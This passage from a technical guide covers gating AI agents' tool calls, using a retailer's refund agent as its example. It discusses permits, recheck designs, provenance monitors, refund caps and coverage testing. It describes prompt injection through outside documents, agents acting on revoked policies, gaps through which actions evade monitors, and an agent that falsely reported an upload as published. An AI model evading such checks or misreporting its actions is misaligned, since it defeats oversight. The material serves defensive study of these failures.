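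Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring one approval to satisfy every condition. If V(J, s) means that approval J meets condition s, the correct test is:

∃J ∀s V(J, s)

In words, a single approval J meets every condition s. The faulty gateway instead tests ∀s ∃J V(J, s), which means that some approval meets each condition, possibly a different one for each condition.

### Expiry and single use

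A permit also needs a time limit. The NSA recommends giving MCP messages an expiry time and replay protection, and cryptographically binding each request to its time and context. Replay protection usually relies on a nonce, a number used only once. The gateway records the nonce when it accepts the permit and refuses any later request that contains the same nonce.

Suppose the approval service issues a permit that lasts for a period τ, and the payment service decides when it has expired. If each clock is within ε of the true time, Santos-Grueiro proves that the payment service will stop accepting the permit no later than τ + 2ε after it was issued. For a two-minute permit and clocks accurate to one second, the limit is two minutes and two seconds. The manager's withdrawal might not take effect until then, so a retailer that wants withdrawals to work immediately also needs a way to revoke permits.

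Making a permit single-use doesn't prevent every duplicate payment. The payment service might issue the refund and then lose its connection before replying. If the agent requests a new permit and tries again, the new nonce is valid, so the service could pay the refund twice. An idempotency key prevents this. It identifies the intended refund and stays the same across retries, so the service can return the earlier result instead of paying again. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

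A short expiry would not reliably prevent the double refund. A 15-minute permit would have expired by 10:20, but if the laptop had reconnected at 10:12, the second payment would still have gone out.

### Rechecking where the effect occurs

The last remedy is to check again at the point where the effect happens. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe such a design. A verifier first traces the proposed action back through the agent's components to an authorised task and checks that each component made only permitted changes. It then issues a permit for one exact action. The component that will carry out the action, which they call the finality sink, doesn't rely on that earlier decision. Immediately before acting, it checks:

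- the permit's signature, and that the permit was meant for this sink
- the identity of the caller and a hash of the exact action
- the current version of the policy, and whether anyone has revoked the grant
- the expiry time, nonce and idempotency key

If finance tightened the refund rule at 10:10, a permit issued under the old rule would fail at 10:20.

Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four fields of work, with 20 variations of each combination. The prototype allowed no harmful effects and completed all 700 legitimate tasks. A simpler system, which combined gateway rules with a permit for the exact action but did not verify what happened between the gateway and the final step, allowed harmful effects in 65.6% of attacks. The full process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

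These results show that the prototype handles the faults its designers built into the test. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, warn against treating the zero as a real-world failure rate. The test used no language model, and the prototype had no production connection to MCP. It kept its nonces and idempotency keys in memory and relied on being able to check a permit and act in one indivisible step. Real payment services retry requests, fail halfway and update their records late. The guarantee also holds only if the sources of authority are honest and correctly configured, and every route to the effect passes through a sink.

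The list of checks has another gap for the retailer, because it covers whether the agent still has authority but not the state of the order.

### The refund at 10:20

If the retailer had adopted all of these remedies and the manager's permit lasted until 10:30, the checks at 10:20 would produce the following results.

| Check | What the gateway finds at 10:20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | `issue_refund` has the same hash as at 10:00 | Pass |
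| Arguments and identity | Same order, amount, card and agent | Pass |
| Expiry | Ten minutes left | Pass |
| Single use | Nobody has used this permit | Pass |
| Idempotency key | The telephone refund did not use this key | Pass |
| Policy and grant | Same refund rule, and the manager has not withdrawn approval | Pass |
| State of the order | €40 already refunded, compared with €0 at 10:00 | Refuse |

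Only the last check stops the second payment. The supplier's refund limit wouldn't stop it, because the two payments total €80, which is less than the €90 the customer paid.

The retailer has to choose which part of the order's state to check. Comparing version numbers is simple and catches every change to the order, but it blocks the refund even if someone has only corrected a delivery address. Comparing the amount already refunded avoids that, but someone then has to think of every fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro explicitly says that the guarantee doesn't cover facts the policy omits. Neither comparison would detect that staff had compensated the customer by bank transfer if they didn't record it on the order.

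Even a check at 10:20 leaves a small gap if the gateway reads the order and sends the payment a second later. Ideally the payment service would make the check and the payment a single operation, but the retailer doesn't control its supplier's software. It can get much of the benefit by reserving refunds in its own order database:

1. Before any refund, the database reserves the amount, but only if the total already refunded or reserved is the same as when the refund was approved. It checks and reserves in one operation.
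2. The gateway or staff member sends the refund to the payment service with an idempotency key.
3. When the service confirms the result, the database records the refund or releases the reservation.

At 10:10 the telephone refund would take the reservation, and the agent's attempt at 10:20 would fail. This works only if staff refunds go through the same database step. If the payment service doesn't reply, the reservation should stay in place until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

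### Repeated approval and fatigue

The retailer could instead ask the manager to approve the refund again at 10:20. That might work for a few refunds a month, but she would have to look up the order each time, and frequent requests would bring back the risk of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Some people avoid the prompts entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting that turns them all off, and says this is unsafe in most situations.

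A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Testing whether people notice dangerous requests would give better evidence. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes Anthropic figures from August in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a controlled study, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. These figures are second-hand and come from a company defending a change to its own product, but they suggest that more prompts would add little protection.

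Software can do most of the rechecking without asking anyone. Santos-Grueiro's monitor added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, and the protected services did not refuse any writes in runs where nothing had changed. The retailer could recheck all 20 of its monthly refunds this way and involve a person only when a check fails.

Standing approvals can then remain, provided they set limits that software can test. "Always allow refunds" is too broad, but "Refund up to €20 for a faulty item, to the original card, at most ten times a day until the end of October" is specific enough for the gateway to issue a separate permit for each refund. The approval should also include the tool's hash, so that a changed tool needs a new approval.

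Each request for a new decision should go to someone who can judge it. If the wording of a tool's description changes, the server's owner should review it, and support staff don't need to see a prompt. If the order has changed, the manager should see that staff refunded €40 at 10:10 and that the agent is asking to refund another €40.

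## Governing what happens after a call is allowed

Suppose the manager approved the €40 refund, nothing has changed since, and the gateway forwards the request. The permit covers only that request. The payment server's reply may still include the customer's whole payment history, and the agent may then open files that the manager was never told about. Actions after the check take four forms, and each needs a different control.

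| What follows the permit | Example at the retailer | Where a check can still act |
|---|---|---|
| The response contains more than the task needs | `find_order` returns a home address and every past order when the agent needed one delivery date | Before the model reads the response |
| The agent retrieves more material | A staff member approves "read the ticket and draft a reply", and the agent then searches the laptop for similar complaints | On each further retrieval |
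| The tool causes further effects | `update_ticket` closes a ticket, and the ticket system starts an automatic refund | In the system where the effect occurs, or in the supplier's settings |
| Permitted calls add up | The agent issues thirteen refunds of €40 | On each call, using a running total |

### Follow-up questions and long-running tasks

A server can respond to an allowed call by asking for more data, so this case belongs with further retrieval. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the payment server could respond to `issue_refund` by asking for the customer's date of birth, text written by the model, or a list of folders. The July revision deprecates the requests for text and folders, but they will keep working for at least twelve months.

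A server may respond to an allowed call by asking for more information, such as a date of birth. The client then resends the call with its answers, but the original arguments, such as the order, amount and card, stay the same. A rule that checks only those arguments will therefore allow the call without checking the date of birth. The gateway should treat the answers, in the `inputResponses` field, as outgoing data and check them separately. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets servers ask questions only while they are handling a client's request, so the gateway can trace each question to a call it permitted.

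A check wrapped around the first call inside the agent's program may run only once, even though the server might receive several requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby SDK collects the answers through functions the developer has registered, then resends the call itself. The Python SDK also runs this loop for the developer. A gateway, by contrast, receives every retry as a new call.

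The server can also attach `requestState`, a string that stores its progress. The client must return it unchanged and may not inspect it. If the string affects authorization, the server must protect it against tampering. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the string include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. The gateway should therefore keep its own copy of the approved arguments and compare each retry with it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a server may also return the string without a question, which suspends the work until the client retries. By then the approval may be out of date.

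A long-running task is mainly a server-side effect that finishes later. A server must not return a task unless the client's request declares support for tasks. The retailer can therefore leave that declaration out of `issue_refund` calls, so that a conforming server has to answer them directly.

For other tools, the gateway's rules have to cover more than `tools/call`. The client polls for the result with `tasks/get` and answers any questions through `tasks/update`, so data can pass in both directions through messages that a rule on tool calls doesn't cover. The July revision also removed `tasks/list`, the request that listed a server's tasks, so the gateway needs its own record of each task's identifier and permit. If the manager withdraws her approval, the gateway can use that record to send a cancellation, but this won't recover money the server has already paid out.

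### Filtering responses before the model reads them

Data that never enters the model's context can't appear in a later email. The boundary that Millstone and colleagues built therefore removes protected fields from each response. For a refund, the retailer could pass on only the order number, item, price paid, delivery date and amount already refunded. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any field the supplier adds later stays out until someone reviews it.

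The filter has to cover every message that can carry results. If it handles only replies to `tools/call`, it will miss attachments the client fetches with `resources/read` and task results it gets through `tasks/get`. The filter can also remove links the agent doesn't need, which makes further retrieval less likely. The agent may still find the same file by another route, so each retrieval needs its own check.

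Free text is harder to filter than fields because a customer may paste her card number into a complaint, or an attachment may name other people. Software can search the text for card numbers and similar patterns, with some mistakes. But as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a content filter can find a social security number in an email but can't detect that the agent wrote the email after reading a confidential database. Even with a perfect filter, detecting that requires a record of what the agent has read.

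### Tracking where data came from

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built called FORGE. It stores each message, tool call and result as an event in a graph, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, the monitor applies the organisation's rules to the graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for databases in which a rule can refer to itself, so a label can pass along a chain of linked events of any length.

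In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. Four of the events matter for the decision:

- v₁: the user asks for the summary.
- v₃: the file system returns the outside document, which the monitor labels untrusted.
- v₅: the file system returns an internal file that the agent has also opened, which the monitor labels sensitive.
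- v₆: the agent tries to send an email to an outside address.

In ordinary logical notation, the rules include these:

Tainted(e) ⇐ Untrusted(e)

Tainted(e) ⇐ DependsOn(e, d) ∧ Tainted(d)

Deny(a) ⇐ ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

An event is tainted if it is untrusted itself or depends on a tainted event. Two similar rules spread the label HasSecret from sensitive events to events that depend on them. The monitor refuses an action that sends data outside if the action is both tainted and labeled HasSecret.

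The email v₆ inherits taint from v₃, an untrusted outside document. It also has the secret label because it depends on the internal file v₅. Since v₆ is an external send, all three conditions hold, and the monitor blocks it. If the agent had read only one of the two files, this rule would have let the email through.

The monitor treats each message from the model as possibly dependent on everything in the history the model received. It does not compare the email's text with either file, so it would refuse v₆ even if the email contained only an accurate summary of the outside document.

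At the retailer, the rule would stop the agent from copying a salary spreadsheet into a reply to a customer, because the customer's ticket is untrusted, the spreadsheet is sensitive and the reply leaves the company. But if the retailer also labelled order records as sensitive, the monitor would block every reply that followed an order lookup. So the label has to identify whose data it is, so that the agent can send a customer her own delivery date.

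A staff member may be entitled to send mail, and an agent may be acting for her, but the content may still come from a file that should stay inside the company. Permission to use the mail tool doesn't settle whether that content can be sent. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can go.

Palumbo and colleagues first tested the monitor with GPT-4.1-mini in five trials. An agent with only a written warning against leaks sent the secret data every time. With FORGE, the agent leaked no data and still completed a harmless version of the task in all five trials. They then ran a larger test with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used. In the results below, the software repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

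| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the tools the agent may use | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with an information-flow rule | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with a provenance rule | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The information-flow rule refuses any consequential call once the context contains untrusted content. The provenance rule checks whether the user requested the particular action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It allowed nearly twice as many tasks to finish as the information-flow rule, with almost the same protection, but still reduced task completion by 21 percentage points. An organisation whose agents handle little sensitive data might reasonably prefer the simpler selection of tools.

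The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the graph records the relevant events and links correctly. For example, FORGE does not cover raw network connections that the agent's own code opens. In the AgentDojo test, it also left the agent's final written answer unchecked, and the few attacks that still had an effect worked through that answer.

### Rules over the whole path of actions

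Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules that depend on earlier steps. Each policy j is a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P_i is the path of steps it has completed, and s* is the step it proposes next. Σ is the state that all the organisation's agents share, such as which of them have read payroll data. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step.

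The retailer could write its mail rule in this form, as a function that returns 1 if s* sends mail outside and P_i includes a read of a staff file, and 0 otherwise. An approved plan can also become a rule, which returns 1 if s* retrieves something from a source the plan doesn't name. The laptop search that followed the staff member's approval would then need its own decision.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest a short summary of the path that the policy engine updates after every step, so the gateway doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. The summary could include the highest sensitivity level reached, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. For the retailer, it would also include the total refunded. The summary works only if it contains every fact that a rule needs, so adding a rule may require adding a field.

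Some of their policies return a score between 0 and 1. If the most sensitive item an agent has read is at level 3 on a scale of 4, for example, an attempt to send data outside scores 0.75. They combine the scores like this:

v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j)

Kaptein and colleagues describe v_i as the probability that the step violates at least one policy, but this is true only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65. If all ten scores depend on the same fact, the true probability could still be 0.1. They acknowledge that many low scores may together block a step that no single policy would, and say that the product from Kyvvu, the company where all three work, treats scores as measures of severity because nobody has calibrated them yet. Their paper contains no experiments. For refunds and mail, rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid the problem,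 since the combined score is then 1 whenever any rule returns 1.

Amazon offers rules about sequences of actions, which it calls "temporal policies", in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Its gateway keeps a history of calls and results for each session, and the policy engine checks each new request against that history. In Amazon's example of a private bank, an agent may trade only if it has looked up the market price within the past 30 seconds. The agent can no longer trade or rebalance a portfolio after 15 minutes without contact with an adviser.

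Another of these rules requires approval for trades of $25,000 or more and lets each approval be used only once. This improves on a simple path rule that looks for an approval anywhere in the history, which would let one approval unlock every later trade. But the rule as printed doesn't check which trade the approval was for. It would accept an approval for a $30,000 trade as permission for a $90,000 one, so the approval also has to be tied to the call's arguments.

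### A cumulative limit on refunds

Suppose the retailer limits each refund to €50 and each session to €500. If R is the total already refunded in the session and a is the new amount, the gateway permits the refund only if:

a ≤ 50 and R + a ≤ 500

An agent stuck in a loop then requests one refund of €40 after another.

| Refund | Total before | Total if permitted | €50 limit per call | €500 limit per session |
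|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | €0 | €40 | Pass | Pass |
| 2nd | €40 | €80 | Pass | Pass |
| 12th | €440 | €480 | Pass | Pass |
| 13th | €480 | €520 | Pass | Refuse |

The per-call limit would never stop the loop. The session cap stops it at the thirteenth refund, after the retailer has paid out €480. A refund of up to €20 could still go through.

The total is correct only if the gateway counts each refund once and at the right time. A refund that needs a confirmation arrives as two calls with different request numbers. If the gateway counted both, six refunds would use €480 of the limit. The gateway should use the idempotency key to match each retry to its refund.

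Simultaneous calls cause the opposite error. If two €40 requests arrive when the total is €440, and the gateway reads that total for both before updating it, both pass and the session reaches €520. The gateway has to check the total and reserve the amount in one operation, as the order database does for each refund. Amazon's engine handles only one authorization request at a time in each session, which helps, but it adds an action to the history only after the action succeeds, so a second refund might pass while the first is still in progress.

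The choice of session matters even more. In AgentCore, the customer decides where a session begins and ends, and a new session identifier starts with an empty history. If the retailer's host opened a session for each ticket, an agent could refund €480 on each of 20 tickets, a total of €9,600, without exceeding the cap. A request without an identifier receives a new one, so if the host always omitted the identifier, refunds would never add up across requests. Amazon also separates sessions by user and deletes events after 24 hours, and any change to the policies invalidates existing sessions.

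The retailer therefore needs a second total that the agent and host can't reset, such as the amount agents refund in a day. It issues about 20 refunds a month through the agent, so a company-wide cap of €500 a day would rarely block a legitimate refund. The order database is a good place for this total because it already reserves each refund. If several copies of the gateway share the total, they all need the latest value. Kaptein and colleagues report that Kyvvu's shared state can lag behind events. They consider this adequate for most rules, but the lag would let simultaneous refunds exceed a cap.

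Customers who copy published sample rules can end up with active policies that don't enforce the limits described. Amazon's bank example sets a cap of $60,000 per session, and its table shows a trade being refused because it would bring the total to $67,000. But the accompanying rule, at least in the copy on HKU SPACE's AI Hub, adds up the cost field of market-price lookups instead of trades. Another rule is meant to match the portfolio number in a trade with one returned by an earlier lookup, but it compares the customer profiles named in the two requests.

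### Revoked instructions in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory between sessions, and retrievals from it may also go unchecked. Suppose the retailer once told its agent that support staff could approve refunds of any size, but finance has since replaced that policy with the €50 limit. Some memory systems mark the old policy as revoked but keep it for audit, so the agent may retrieve both versions.

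Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents follow revoked policies that remain in memory, using five memory systems and nine language models. They stored a revoked policy alongside its replacement, asked an ordinary question and recorded whether the agent chose the action the current policy forbade. The nine scenarios included bank transfers, data exports and the deletion of backups.

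Two memory systems, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with a setting changed to include expired records, returned the revoked policy even though they had marked it as no longer current. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The agent received the text of both policies without the label showing which was current, and it chose the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

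Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced the rate of forbidden choices to zero. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%. Filtering the agent's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, even though the filter had the text of the revoked policy.

In a separate test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues gave agents simulated tools, including a file reader, a command shell and a way to send data out. They ran four tasks ten times with each of the nine models, for a total of 360 runs in each of four conditions.

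| Condition | When it acts | Runs with a dangerous tool call | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 62 (17.2%) | 9 |
| Filter on revoked records | Before the agent reads | 8 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Guard that also looks for contradictions | Before the agent reads | 8 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Rule against dangerous shell commands | At the tool | 62 (17.2%) | 7 |

The two earlier controls removed the old permission from the agent's context before the agent read it, so the agent had less reason to propose the dangerous action. The rule at the tool left the permission in place. It refused a command in only nine runs, because most of what the revoked policy allowed was not on the rule's list of dangerous commands.

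### How far the memory result carries

The comparison supports only a limited conclusion because the filter could use a label that identified the revoked policy, while the rule at the tool had only a fixed set of dangerous commands. Shen and colleagues did not test a tool check that looks up the policy now in force, like the last-moment check in Zheng and Yang's design. Such a check could refuse an action that only a revoked policy allowed. FORGE also acts at the tool, after the agent has read the malicious document, and it still stopped the leak in all five trials. The information available to a check seems to matter at least as much as the check's location.

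The result should also apply to other retrieved material with a reliable label. If the retailer's document store marks a refund policy as withdrawn, the gateway can remove it from search results before the agent reads it. A customer's ticket or an outside web page has no such label. In the memory study, even the memory stores often lacked one. When Shen and colleagues described a policy change in ordinary prose, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in only four of nine scenarios.

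A filter on reading also cannot prevent harm that has causes other than bad information. Thirteen valid refunds can together exceed a cap even if no instruction is outdated, and an agent can misapply a correct policy. In eight runs, agents still called a dangerous tool after the filter had removed the revoked policy. The retailer needs the refund cap however it handles memory.

A filter can also miss revoked information that has been stored in a new form. Shen and colleagues let an agent act on a revoked policy, then stored its decision as a new record, which had no revoked label. With the filter on, the next agent made the forbidden choice in 71.6% of runs. The rate was 7.5% when the decision went through Graphiti's ordinary process for adding memories, which kept few of these decisions as current records. Without the filter, review by a second agent offered little protection. When the first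 agent had chosen the forbidden action, a reviewer that consulted the same memory also chose it in 341 of 354 runs.

Data-flow tracking could help if the monitor labeled the stored decision as dependent on a revoked policy and passed that label on, as FORGE does for untrusted content. The memory store would have to keep the label with the record, and the label would have to be enforced on later reads. Neither research team has tested this combination.

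### False refusals and stored history

A control that withholds information can withhold the wrong information. The guard in the memory study compares records and removes the older of two that seem to conflict, which helps when the store doesn't label revoked records. But in one test with mem0, it also withheld 6 of 24 current facts. An earlier version guessed which record was older from the order of the search results. On a store without dates, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of forbidden choices rose from zero to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older.

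Refusals do less damage when the agent learns the reason and has a permitted alternative. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer-service work, using three models and rules translated from the written policies of an airline and a shop. With FORGE, task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When FORGE blocked a cancellation that the policy didn't allow, for example, the agent could correct its mistake. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. These rules also expressed what the task required, whereas the information-flow rule on AgentDojo often blocked legitimate work.

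Checking the rules takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's program. The larger delay comes from what agents do after a refusal. In a system for drug-safety research, FORGE blocked 40 attempts to read a database without approval, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. The average run lengthened from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

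The stored history used to protect the salary spreadsheet may itself contain salaries. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping labels and decisions separately from the content of each step, with stricter access to the content. The retailer could discard the text of a response and keep only its source, sensitivity and time. If the gateway loses the history, restarting the refund total from zero would allow every session another €500, so refunds should wait until the gateway has recovered the total from the order database.

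### Effects inside a supplier's server

None of these controls can extend to what a supplier's server does after it receives a call. The result returned to an MCP client need not list everything the server did. If `update_ticket` starts an automatic refund of €40, the reply may show only that the ticket is closed. The gateway's total would remain at €480, although the retailer had paid out €520. During a long-running task, the client may receive only a status such as `working` until the task ends.

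The retailer can sometimes act where the effect occurs, by turning off automatic refunds in the ticket system or revoking the credential that lets that system reach the payment service. If it needs automatic refunds, the order database should take its refund total from the payment service's records, which include refunds from every source. The gateway would then refuse the agent's next refund, but it couldn't have prevented the automatic one.

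The retailer has no such point for the ticket supplier's translation connector, because the text never reaches a system the retailer controls. A contract can require the supplier to name the companies that receive ticket text and to give notice of changes, but the retailer would be relying on the supplier's word. The retailer could also revoke the connector's access to tickets, keep sensitive text out of them, or accept the transfer and record it as an exclusion with a named owner.

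## Testing coverage and reading the logs

The automatic refund in the ticket system never reaches the retailer's gateway, so the gateway doesn't log it. Suppose the agent causes 20 refunds in a month and only 12 pass through the gateway. The log will contain 12 refund requests, each with a decision, so coverage calculated from that log will be 100%. If only two refunds went through the gateway the following month, the result would still be 100%.

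A coverage test therefore needs a second record, made by something other than the policy layer. For refunds, this can be the payment service's ledger; for mail, the mail service's list of sent messages; and for file search, the laptop's record of opened files. Zheng and Yang distinguish an agent's proposal, a control's admission of it, and the effect in the outside world. The gateway's log covers only the proposals and admissions that reached the gateway. The test takes each effect in the second record and looks for the matching decision in the log.

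### Triggering each effect by every known route

The retailer can run the test in a copy of its systems, with a test payment account, invented customers and mailboxes it owns. The copy should have the same connections, settings and policy files as the live systems, since any of them may contain a gap.

1. Take the effects that the policy has to cover and write beside each one every route in the inventory that could cause it.
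2. With the policy layer off, trigger the effect by each route and confirm that it appears in the second record.
3. Turn the policy layer on and try each route twice, once with an action the policy permits and once with one it forbids. Give every attempt its own amount or reference so that nobody confuses two of them.
4. Compare the record of effects with the record of decisions.

The second step is easy to skip. If the test account is empty, a test refund will fail whether or not the gateway is on, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the gateway blocked it.

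Zheng and Yang point out that email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent can all send out the same data, so a test of `send_mail` covers only one route.

A script should make most of the attempts, running where the agent runs and using the agent's credentials. A model may decline to issue a forbidden refund, and then the tester has learned something about the model but nothing about the route. The results for refunds might look like this:

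| Attempt | Payment service's test ledger | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund`, within the rule | Refund | Permit | Covered |
| `issue_refund`, above the price paid | Nothing | Refusal | Covered |
| Ticket change that starts an automatic refund | Refund | Permit for a ticket change | Not covered |
| Payment website, with a staff login | Refund | Nothing | Not covered |
| Direct request with an old token | Nothing | Nothing | Closed by the payment service |

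The gateway permitted the ticket change, but it had checked only that the agent could edit a ticket. The payment service rejected the old token, so that attempt produced neither a refund nor a decision. The service's list of rejected requests should confirm that the attempt arrived, since a request sent to a mistyped address would also have produced neither.

For file search, the tester can put a harmless file containing a unique phrase outside the folder of product manuals, ask for the file, and check whether the phrase appears in anything the agent receives.

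### An observer outside the controls

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small experiment in which a coding agent carried out short tasks in a software repository. Some of the tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, material the agent read during the task contained an instruction to do something harmful, such as disclosing a secret or changing a protected file.

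They compared five set-ups. One had no controls, one had a guard that checked each proposed call, and one had a sandbox that blocked the network and protected certain files. The fourth combined the guard and the sandbox, and added a mediator outside the sandbox to deliver requests the guard had approved. The fifth also checked the content of those requests.

The observer worked the same way whichever controls were in force. Before each run, it put a new made-up secret in the agent's workspace, recorded the state of the files and started two local web services to receive uploads. Afterwards, it compared the files with their earlier state and searched everything the services had received for the secret. It did not use the controls' own logs to determine what had happened.

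| Controls | Harmful attack runs, first set | Legitimate runs completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Legitimate runs completed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
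| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

When the mediator restored the uploads that the sandbox had blocked, some of the disclosures resumed too. The guard's rule checked a request's destination but not its contents, so the secret could leave in a request to the approved service. A decision log would have shown each of these requests as an ordinary permit. The retailer's mail rule has the same weakness, because it checks the address but not the text.

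The agent's account is poor evidence too. In a later test of 12 runs, a strict content rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent said it had published the report. Measures of task success didn't reveal the harm either. In the first set, all 70 attack runs passed the check for completing the legitimate task, including the 11 that caused harm.

The study is small, with one locally run model, hand-written tasks and two repeats of each, so its percentages say little about other systems. Its problems with measurement are more widely useful, because anyone who tests coverage will probably meet them:

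- Half of the attack runs in the first set caused no harm even without controls. If an attack never works, its failure under the sandbox is no evidence that the sandbox stopped it.
- The observer missed some effects. In a separate test of 72 runs, a wider search of the saved records found three disclosures that the original search had not. In the two main sets, the observer's check for harm could not detect deleted files, or changes that the agent reversed before the run ended.
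- Twelve runs in another test, of 80, ended in an error in the model that judged proposed calls. Singh and Srinivasa left them unscored. With the guard alone, 4 of the 8 scored attack runs caused harm, and the true figure could have been as high as 8 of 12.
- Under strict scoring, every set-up in the 72-run test completed two of six legitimate runs. The equal totals hid different failures, since some set-ups had refused harmless uploads while others had allowed them and failed on formatting.
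- Both harmful runs under the content check in the second set were repeats of one task, so they count as one weakness found twice.

The strict content rule also shows why the retailer should test permitted actions. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a form the rule didn't recognise. A version that accepted several forms of line break allowed the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks. A test of only forbidden actions would have given the two versions the same score.

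### Coverage rate and escape rate

A policy layer can decide correctly on every call it receives and still receive too few. Published measures mostly concern the quality of the decisions. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, define a violation escape rate for AgentBound-Bench, a benchmark that they have designed but for which they have not yet reported results:

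escape rate = violations executed / total violations

A violation is an action that breaks the policy. Each test scenario supplies an action, the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's rules and the site's description of what the action does. The benchmark fixes the correct verdict in advance, so no language model affects the score. Kaul and colleagues treat any agent that can bypass the policy layer as outside the boundary of their system.

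That boundary can change the result greatly. Suppose a tester sends ten forbidden refunds through the retailer's gateway and it refuses them all, so the escape rate is 0 of 10. The tester then tries ten more through the ticket system and the payment website. The payment service's own limits stop four, and the other six go through. Over all the routes, the escape rate is 6 of 20, or 30%.

The two weaknesses combine in a simple way. Let c be the share of attempted violations that reach the policy layer, and e the share of those that it wrongly lets through. If nothing else stops the others, the share of violations that take effect is:

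(1 − c) + c × e

With c at 60% and e at 5%, 43% of violations take effect. Perfect decisions would reduce this only to 40%, while raising c to 90% without improving the decisions would reduce it to 14.5%. For the retailer, closing the other routes to a refund would therefore stop far more violations than refining the gateway's rules. The coverage rate measured on ordinary work is only a rough guide to c, because violations may take different routes from everyday actions.

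A high coverage rate alone is not enough either. A gateway that permits every refund can have coverage and escape rates of 100%. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a mathematical study of a control layer for coding agents, also separates coverage from refusals. In its model, no unsafe action of a specified kind can execute if mediation is complete and at least one check blocks each such action. The paper assumes both conditions, which the mathematics cannot establish, and requires a benchmark to measure refusals and coverage separately.

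### Reconciling a month of effects

Tests in a copy of the system show which routes the policy layer covers. Logs from the live system show how much the agent uses each route, and they may reveal a route nobody listed.

Suppose the retailer examines a month when the ticket system was still issuing automatic refunds. It collects the effects from the order database, ticket system, mail service and payment service. Staff also issue refunds, so it sets aside those with a staff reservation in the order database. It then looks for the decision behind each of the agent's effects. A refund matches only if the gateway permitted a refund for the same order, amount and card before the payment went out.

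| Effect | In the systems' own records | Matched to a prior decision | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup that returns a customer's address | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Ticket change | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Message to a customer | 80 | 62 | 77.5% |
| Refund | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All effects | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The overall rate of 94%, like the 99% figure for the retailer's first policy, mostly reflects lookups and ticket changes. Eight of the 20 refunds have no matching decision. Five of these were automatic refunds that followed a ticket change. The other three went through the payment website under a staff member's login. They were discovered because they had no reservation in the order database and the staff member said she hadn't made them. The 18 unmatched messages were public replies posted through `update_ticket`, which the mail rule doesn't cover.

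The coverage rate depends heavily on how strictly the retailer matches refunds to permits. If it accepted any permit from the same session, the five automatic refunds would match the permits for the ticket changes that started them. Coverage of refunds would rise from 60% (12 of 20) to 85% (17 of 20), with no change in what the gateway controls. The retailer should report the matching rule along with the rate.

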